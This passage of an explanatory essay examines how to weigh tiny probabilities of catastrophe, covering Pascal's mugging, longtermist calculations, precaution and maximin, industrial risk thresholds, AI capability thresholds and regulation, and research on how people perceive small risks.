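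The problem arises even when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10 billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. The second increases the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years and the misery by one second. If 10 billion years is close enough to the limit on value, the first bet is better, because the extra second matters more than all the extra years.

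A limit also makes the value of helping people depend on things that nobody can affect. If enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies, total value is near the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Wilkinson notes that, with a limit, the size of the stakes can change which option is better. A person might prefer a 90 per cent chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain, but reverse the choice when both numbers of lives are a billion times larger.

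For catastrophes, the relevant limit is on how *bad* an outcome can be, and Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit even less plausible. Suppose 800 million deaths is close to the limit. A government might then have to prefer a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies to a 1.1 per cent chance that a tenth of humanity dies. A limit far beyond human extinction would avoid that result, but it would give less protection against a mugger who threatened larger numbers of people.

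Some rules make decisions more cautious by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. In the best-known one, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a function *r* changes the probabilities before anyone multiplies them by the outcomes. The value of a prize *y* with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, is

r(p) × value of y

If *r* squares the probability, a one in a million chance of winning counts as one in a trillion. The mugger can offset this by promising a prize a million times larger, so the rule prevents fanaticism only if value also has a limit.

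The same rule makes threats *more* effective. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, squaring the 99 per cent chance of avoiding it gives 98.01 per cent. That leaves the disaster with a weight of 1.99 per cent, about twice its probability. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens deaths instead of promising happy days, so the rule would make his victim willing to pay about twice as much.

Being unsure which of these views is right may not prevent fanaticism either. If a person weighs moral theories by how likely each is to be true, as many philosophers recommend, a theory with no limit on value can dominate the sum even if they think it unlikely to be true. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone who weighs theories this way will act like a fanatic. They take this as a possible reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

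### Counting future generations

Real arguments about extinction can involve enormous numbers of lives without assuming magic. As Kosonen (2023) explains in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, so many people might live in the future that even a tiny chance of affecting it could outweigh everything an action does in the near term.

The best-known calculation is in Bostrom (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 100 million lives on average. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) uses this reasoning in a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger's argument needs only plausible facts about the long-term future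 and a tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction saves ten lives on average.

The philosopher David Thorstad replies that such sums rest on confusing the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period, and on assuming that later risk will be low. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive about ten centuries, not ten million. Even removing all of *this* century's risk would gain only about one century on average, because the risk would be 10 per cent again in the next.

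| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future if humanity survives this century | Gain from removing this century's 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 centuries | 1 century |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 100 centuries |
| None for a billion years | 10 million centuries | 1 million centuries |

If the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 lives on average, not 100 million. Cutting the risk over the whole billion years by the same amount would take a much larger change. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, people would have to lower the risk in every century to about one in 540,000.

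Supporters of the larger figure can answer that this may be an unusually dangerous period, after which humanity will control its technologies or spread to other planets. They don't need to be confident of this. If there is just a 1 per cent chance that later centuries are safe for a billion years, removing this century's risk gains about 10,000 centuries on average, almost all of them from that 1 per cent chance. The future may still have great value, but Thorstad's criticism shows that this value depends heavily on a guess about risks in the distant future, for which there is hardly any evidence.

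### A small risk and a small chance of making a difference

A 1 or 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe over several decades is far larger than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. People routinely insure their houses against less likely events. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post that defends ignoring some probabilities, still objects to calling every argument about low probabilities and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. A government can also justify acting on a risk of this size without counting future generations, because the chance of saving people now alive can justify the cost of a cheap enough measure.

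But even if the risk is large, the chance that one person or one grant will change the outcome may be tiny. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against global catastrophes would cost up to $400 billion and, they estimate, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If every dollar contributed equally, a $4,000 donation would have about a one in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With at least five billion lives at stake, the donation would still save a twentieth of a life on average, which works out to $80,000 for each life saved.

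With a cutoff of one in a million, the donation is worthless but the package counts in full, even though the package is equal to 100 million donations of that size. If each donor applied the cutoff to their own gift, none would give, although together they could achieve something they all think worthwhile. Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the case for prioritising the far future.

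The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Similarly, a seat belt hardly ever saves a life on any particular journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the same forum, agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, because it reduces a person's overall risk. But it denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

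Small chances add up in these cases but not in the mugging. If a million people each have an independent one in a million chance of preventing a disaster, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will succeed. Having a million people pay the mugger would barely raise the chance of success, because every payment depends on the same absurd claim.

Many small grants to reduce AI risk by testing models, investigating incidents and improving security may each add a little protection, much as each vote adds to a total. But if a project's success depends on one speculative theory with a one in a billion chance of being right, a thousand more donors can't raise its chance of success above one in a billion.

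## Setting rules when the probability is disputed

Governments and companies have to make rules about AI before anyone can settle how dangerous it is. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after months of argument. Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them.

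The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from dangers that nobody can assign a probability to. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that policymakers never face such a danger, because any choice, including doing nothing, implies a probability.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that choices imply probabilities but doubts that those probabilities deserve any trust. He notes that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities. He thinks complete ignorance is rare and that regulators more often face *bounded* uncertainty, in which they can place a probability between, say, 1 and 5 per cent but can't say where in that range it lies.

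### An example with three options

An imaginary regulator must decide how to regulate a new kind of AI for the next ten years. A catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. The regulator can leave the technology alone, require safeguards that cost $50 billion and halve the risk, or ban it, which removes the risk but gives up $1 trillion of benefits. The middle columns show each option's cost plus its expected harm.

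| Option | Chance of catastrophe 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2,000 billion | $20 trillion |
| Safeguards | $60 billion | $150 billion | $1,050 billion | $20.05 trillion |
| Ban | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1 trillion |

Each option is the cheapest at one of the three probabilities. If the regulator's advisers disagree about the probability, they will disagree about the policy too, unless they can find a rule that doesn't depend on the probability.

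### Precaution and the worst case

Under most versions of the precautionary principle, policymakers should act firmly against an extreme threat even when nobody knows its probability. One reason for the principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that governments have often ignored early warnings and allowed avoidable damage.

In the example, the principle rules out doing nothing but doesn't help the regulator choose between safeguards and a ban. It also has conflicting implications when every option is dangerous. Phillips-Robins points out that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. In the worst case, a ban would therefore prevent those cures.

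A more exact rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example this is the ban, because it can't cost more than $1 trillion. Maximin ranks the safeguards last, below doing nothing, because a catastrophe could still happen even after spending the $50 billion. Maximin therefore doesn't help a regulator reduce a risk they can't remove completely. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics, where every available policy leaves some chance of disaster.

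Maximin can also make a regulator absurdly cautious. The regulator would have to reject a heart drug that saves thousands of lives if there were a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger. Defenders of maximin can answer that they recommend it only when the probability is unknown, and that the regulator in this example knows it.

The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suited situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and might suffer an unacceptable outcome if they took the risk. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, added that the threat has to be realistic. People disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and extinction is unacceptable. But few people are indifferent to the gains, which include the lives that LEAP's experts expected rapid AI progress to save.

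Gardiner argued that genetically modified crops met Rawls's conditions, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. People who apply maximin to AI could make the same mistake, because a worst case can seem realistic when a technology is new and much less realistic after decades of use.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but lists four circumstances in which it is attractive. In the first two, the worst outcomes are either very bad and fairly likely, or unlikely but bad enough to dominate the expected harm. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour removing such outcomes, in which case maximin adds nothing. The third is that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, though larger losses are usually rarer than smaller ones, even in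 a heavy tail. The fourth is true Knightian uncertainty.

Even then, he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. If a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it under maximin would be foolish. This comparison requires only the rough size of each outcome, not its probability. It may not help much with advanced AI, because the harm from extinction and the loss of the technology's benefits could both be enormous.

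### Taleb and Tetlock on forecasting the tail

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo defend precaution on statistical grounds in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). They argue that when losses are heavy-tailed, nobody can collect enough cases to forecast the average. If a fifth of the cases account for 80 per cent of the total, they say, it would take about 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve.

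Taleb and colleagues would therefore limit people's exposure to such losses instead of forecasting them. Dutch engineers, for example, build dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record. When a threat to survival can multiply as an epidemic does, Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before people take the risk. They think more uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while it is still on the ground.

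They also dismissed the use of forecasting tournaments for tail risks as a "masquerade". A forecaster who gives the probability that deaths will exceed some number hasn't estimated how far they could exceed it, and the losses depend on that.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their tournaments were never designed to measure tails. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to short-range questions, so the organisers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening.

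Their stronger argument is about false alarms. By their rough estimates, superforecasters who want to catch 99 per cent of real events have to accept false alarms in 90 per cent of the cases where nothing happens. If they aim to catch only half, that rate falls to 16 per cent. Suppose people warn about 1,000 new technologies, of which ten are dangerous. A policy that aims to catch 99 per cent of the dangerous ones would stop virtually all ten, but also about 890 harmless technologies. One that aims to catch half would stop about 160 harmless technologies and miss five dangerous ones.

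Tetlock and colleagues say that forecasters can't choose the threshold for raising an alarm, because it depends on how much society values safety. Better forecasting can still reduce errors at any threshold. Ordinary forecasters who catch half the real events raise false alarms in 31 per cent of cases where no event occurs, nearly twice the rate for superforecasters.

Someone also has to decide which warnings are too implausible to act on. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could veto a technology. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but dismissing a claim as frivolous means judging its probability to be very low, so Tetlock and colleagues are right on this point.

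Tetlock and colleagues' research on forecasting training doesn't show that anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe. They expect the benefits of the training to fade as events get rarer, and nobody knows how quickly. Taleb's method estimates the shape of a tail from its most extreme cases, so it needs a record of past cases. He and Cirillo could apply it to epidemics because they had records of 72 of them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

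### Choices that hold up across the range

A robust choice is tolerable under every estimate that people take seriously, though it may not be the best under any of them. To find one, the regulator can work out, at each probability, how much more each option costs than the cheapest. The difference reaches $1 trillion for having no rule, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and $980 billion for a ban, if the chance is 0.1 per cent. For safeguards it never exceeds $50 billion, so advisers whose estimates differ a hundredfold could all accept them.

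Sunstein recommends a related method, break-even analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it without trying to narrow the range. In the example, safeguards cost less than doing nothing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent, and less than a ban if it is below 9.5 per cent. Advisers who agree that the chance lies between those figures can recommend safeguards without agreeing on a more precise estimate.

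Both methods depend on which estimates the regulator includes in the range. The ban becomes the robust choice once the highest estimate passes about 19 per cent. If the range includes a 50 per cent chance, safeguards could cost about $4 trillion more than a ban. At the February 2026 summit of leaders in existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment from all causes was 25 per cent. To decide whether to include estimates from people like these leaders, the regulator has to judge how likely they are to be right, so a robust method reduces the dispute about probability but doesn't end it.

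### Paying to keep options open

If better evidence may arrive later, a regulator can pay for the ability to act on it. Suppose research over the next two years has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the catastrophe is 50 per cent likely, and will otherwise show that it is 0.1 per cent likely. If the regulator must choose now, safeguards are the best option, at an expected cost of $559 billion. If it can wait and impose a ban only if the research puts the probability at 50 per cent, the expected cost falls to $118 billion.

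The ability to wait and then stop is therefore worth up to $441 billion. It is worth about $80 billion even if the chance of alarming evidence is only one in 100, so people who disagree widely about the risk can agree to pay for it. But it is worth much less if the catastrophe could happen during the two years, and nothing if the regulator can't stop the technology.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked for an option of this kind in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wanted the US government to back international work on technical tools and oversight that would let people "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they didn't ask for a pause. The signatories included Dario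 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The statement's signatories argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, which presumably made it easier to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment about a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, more mildly mentioned a "possible need for coordination mechanisms" and hoped companies would start designing them voluntarily.

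One objection is that preparing to act can become an excuse for delay. Taleb and colleagues warn against putting off a decision just because people will know more later, since an extreme event may happen first. Another objection is that the people asking for these tools work for the leading companies, which might benefit if governments slowed down their rivals. And unless governments agree beforehand on what evidence would justify using the tools to slow down, they will have the same argument about probability later, with less time to settle it.

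### Limits in other industries

Other industries settle part of that argument in advance by setting a risk threshold, a level of probability and harm above which an activity must change or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. American nuclear regulators use safety goals to help judge whether all plants need a new protective measure, but the goals don't decide individual cases.

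Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. It treats a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. The system is close to a worst-case rule above the upper limit and a cost-benefit rule, tilted towards safety, below it.

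Suppose an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity at random. LEAP's medians for 2050 would then give each person a yearly risk of death of about one in 25,000 with slow AI progress and one in 5,000 with rapid progress. The slow case falls in HSE's middle zone. The rapid case is twice HSE's limit, even though a tenth of humanity is the smallest death toll that the panel's question allowed.

### From a chemical plant to the whole world

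Limits on each person's risk don't distinguish between 50 separate deaths and one accident that kills 50 people. HSE therefore also treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people there is above one in 5,000 a year.

Engineers extend such a limit to other death tolls with an F–N curve, an exceedance curve of the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. They draw it on scales where each step is a factor of ten, and the slope shows how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. The withdrawn HSE guidance used a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, it would have to be a hundred times as rare.

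| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency, slope −1 | Highest frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | once in 50,000 years | once in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | once in 500,000 years | once in 50 million years |
| 820 million or more | once in 82 billion years | once in about 10¹⁸ years |

With a slope of −1, a site exactly at the limit has about 0.023 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 50 to 500 people, and the same number from accidents that kill 500 to 5,000. The rule therefore gives a death the same weight in either range. With a slope of −2, the limit allows only a tenth as many expected deaths in the larger range as in the smaller one, so the rule treats a death in a very large accident as worse. TÜV's *Societal risk criteria*, a page from an engineering consultancy, notes that a steep slope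 favours designs that can't cause very large accidents. HSE's guidance reported that researchers had questioned building this aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and HSE preferred to judge sites by expected deaths.

The last row extends the line to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The limit would be one such event in 82 billion years, about six times the age of the universe. Assuming slow progress, LEAP's experts gave a probability equal to about once in 2,500 years, over 30 million times the limit. Almost any estimate that allows for human error would also exceed the limit, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than one in 82 billion. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

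The original number reflects the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Government ministers judged that risk to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the number may not suit even the risk of a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. No minister or parliament has made a similar judgment about a risk to everyone on Earth.

The British limit also applies to each site separately. If all of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were exactly at the limit, it would expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every three or four years. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, a separate limit for each AI developer would let the total risk grow with every new company.

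HSE's two kinds of limit also give very different results when an accident could kill everyone. A one in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year would just meet the limit on each person's risk, but it would have to be 82 million times lower to meet the extended line.

### Risk and capability thresholds for AI

An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given cyber disaster. A capability threshold instead limits what a model may be able to do unless the company has added safeguards. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because they concern the harm itself. Risk thresholds also let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons equally strictly, and make it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable.

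Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that has to keep its estimate below a threshold has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose a company will accept its model adding one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. It estimates that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a one in a million chance of success without AI. The model can then raise each group's chance to six in a million before the company reaches its limit. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill that would have that effect. If safeguards stopped nine in ten groups from getting help, the model could raise the chance for each of the others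 to about 51 in a million.

Testers can measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work, but a company setting a capability threshold has to guess how many groups want to kill a million people. If there are 200 such groups instead of 20, the same threshold allows ten times the risk. A company that publishes only the threshold hides its guess, so critics can't challenge it.

Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is also difficult. For example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had passed an early warning threshold. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to great harm, not how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if other obstacles would stop an attack.

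At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must allow a safety margin and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability or death toll, so each company must propose and justify its own limit.

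### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

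The British limit sets both a number of casualties and a frequency, but this definition sets only a number of casualties, so a company that estimates a one in 5,000 chance must decide for itself whether this is "material". The definition also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as human extinction, so a company can assess "catastrophic risk" without estimating how far the tail extends.

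The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

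New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's October think-tank report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But nothing sets a substantive safety standard that an advanced model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) pointed out in November in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. California has since created a voluntary system of approved auditors. In September its governor asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks and kill switches.

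Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced bills in December on independent oversight of developers and on AI that improves itself. A draft federal law, not yet formally introduced at the time, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models.

### Whether tails dominate official decisions

Some officials plan for tail risks. The Dutch build their dykes to withstand extreme floods, and American aviation rules cap failure rates far below any that an airline could observe in a few years of flying. In both cases, engineers have physical models and long records to work from.

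Official cost-benefit analyses often leave out extreme outcomes. Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that some of the climate models behind the US government's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide did not consider extreme warming. No public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of reducing the risk from pandemics, bioterrorism or misaligned AI. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

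This evidence is a few years old and covers only public documents. Governments may well keep their analyses of bioterrorism secret. But the evidence fits Weitzman's 2009 complaint that climate analyses cut off the worst part of the tail. Academic estimates such as Jones's spending model for AI show that economists can attempt the calculation, so the method isn't the only obstacle.

Even a numerical limit doesn't guarantee action. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's major hazard sites exceeded its limit for accidents with 50 deaths. Under its guidance, since withdrawn, HSE's policy was not to force operators to reduce this kind of risk where the danger to each individual was acceptable, but to ask them to take affordable measures voluntarily. By contrast, Britain introduced compulsory licences for adventure activity centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993,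 although HSE acknowledges that the risk of death had been low.

*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, argues that incentives to prevent extinction are weak because the costs fall on particular people now, while the benefits are spread across the world and the future. Most of the people who would gain are not yet born, so they can't vote, buy insurance or sue.

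To counter this neglect, Phillips-Robins proposes that American agencies report every year on the catastrophic risks in their fields, including experts' estimates of probability and harm. Agencies would still use cost-benefit analysis, but when its result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to explain in words why the policy made sense.

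## How people understand small chances of disaster

People who hear that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance tend either to dismiss it or to treat it as much more likely than that. Psychologists and economists have studied this for half a century, mostly through decisions about insurance and gambles for modest sums, and far fewer of them have asked people directly about extinction.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

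McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of loss ranging from 1 to 90 per cent. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 per cent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than that.

The researchers then raised the loss to $40, kept the chance at 1 per cent and ran 50 rounds. The split lasted throughout, so practice didn't remove it. An average can hide a split like this. If half the bidders offered nothing and half offered 80 cents, the average would equal the expected loss of 40 cents, though nobody had bid that amount.

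*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes the same split in an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. People may not take the very vague probability of an AI catastrophe as seriously, because some doubt that AI could cause one at all, whereas the people in the experiment knew that the loss was possible.

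The same pattern appears in real insurance markets. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010), a review of earlier research, reports that consumers tend to show either very little interest in catastrophe insurance or "bizarre enthusiasm" for it.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some people pay nothing for protection. In the laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The paper discusses the possibility that people refuse to protect themselves against anything below some threshold of probability. Some philosophers recommend the same rule for far smaller probabilities. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest instead that finding out the probability of a rare event takes effort, and that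 a reasonable person may decide not to bother. That may be true of homeowners on a flood plain, but it can't explain the zero bids in the 1993 experiment, where people already knew the odds.

### How much weight a small probability gets

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* that people choose as if they replaced each probability with a "decision weight". Someone who gives a 1 per cent risk a weight of 4 per cent would pay roughly four times the expected loss to avoid it.

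Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions comparing gambles with certain gains or losses. For example, a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 has an expected loss of $5, but the median student considered it as bad as losing $8 for certain. For losses, the formula that fitted the choices was

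w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1 ÷ 0.69)

| Probability of loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

When a risk falls tenfold, from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the formula implies that the weight people give the risk falls less than fivefold, so the improvement seems smaller than it is. The formula also gives extra weight to removing a risk completely. Suppose one safeguard cuts a risk of extinction from 1 to 0.9 per cent, and another cuts a different extinction risk from 0.1 per cent to zero. Each saves about 8.2 million lives on average, but under the formula the second cut counts about three times as much.

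The top two rows of the table are the least reliable. Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits well between 5 and 95 per cent, and they never tested a probability below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, their results were uneven. The median student considered a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as a certain loss of $3, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14. These answers imply weights of about 1.5 and 3.5 per cent for the same probability. A smooth curve also hides any split like the one among the insurance bidders.

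The students received a flat fee whatever they chose, but large rewards don't seem to remove the effect, at least for gains. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. The Beijing students still valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at three times its expected value, on average.

A team led by Ruggeri (2020) repeated most of the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and again found that people gave small probabilities too much weight. But about three quarters of the effects the team measured were smaller than in the original.

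*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. People's average sensitivity to changes in probability was 0.68, where 1 would mean that they responded in full. But the estimates varied widely, partly with how researchers asked the question, and the differences that Imai and colleagues could identify explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. It would therefore be a mistake to use a figure like 8.4 to correct what people say about AI.

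### Reading about a risk and living with it

People respond differently to a risk when they learn about it from experience than when they read its probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles or between a gamble and a certain amount. Half the students read the probabilities. The others pressed two buttons on a screen to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making one choice for real money.

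In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled the outcomes. In another, they chose between a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of winning 3. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the larger, less likely prize, compared with 12 per cent of those who had sampled the outcomes.

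The samplers typically drew only about seven times from each option. Someone who samples a 10 per cent risk seven times has about a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. For a 1 per cent risk, that chance rises to 93 per cent. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccines. Parents may read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, while most doctors have given it many times without seeing a seizure.

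*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) confirmed the difference between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, using more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The size of the difference depended on the type of choice. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the difference remained when there was almost no sampling error. Barron and Ursino found that people could give a rare event too little weight in their choices while overestimating its probability when asked. A person could therefore tell a pollster that AI has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and still behave as though the chance were zero.

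These experiments tested events much more common and less serious than an AI catastrophe. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability up to 20 per cent as rare, and the largest loss in their study was worth 64 cents. If the results carry over to AI, people will tend to give extinction too much weight, because they can learn about it only from descriptions. But they also use AI every day without a catastrophe, and each uneventful year may make the danger seem less real.

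### When fear matters more than the odds

Cass Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for cases in which people react strongly to a bad outcome and hardly consider how likely it is. His examples include an experiment from 2001 by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. The median answers were:

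| What people would pay to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives a 99 per cent chance about 24 times the weight of a 1 per cent chance. When the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold. The probability made little difference once people imagined the pain of a shock, and the amount they would pay to avoid one rose by less than half.

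A frightening description of an AI catastrophe might also make a 0.1 per cent chance seem nearly as bad as a 10 per cent one. But extinction is much harder to imagine than an electric shock to one person, so it might cause less fear even though it is far worse.

### The number of victims

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer in one group was 20 per cent. To help a second group see how much larger extinction is, the researchers first asked them the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. That group's median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent.

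That is still very high for anyone who judges risks by expected deaths. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as the city, so even someone who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain should give extinction top priority at a probability of about 0.012 per cent.

The city question also didn't change how people ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, and neither did 10 to 15 minutes of training in calculating expected value. After the training, 85 per cent of people got at least two of three practice problems right, so most could do the calculation. But the median probability at which they would give extinction top priority was 20 per cent, almost the same as the 22 per cent among people without training. Their median estimate of the actual chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the others, so the training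 made extinction seem further from deserving top priority.

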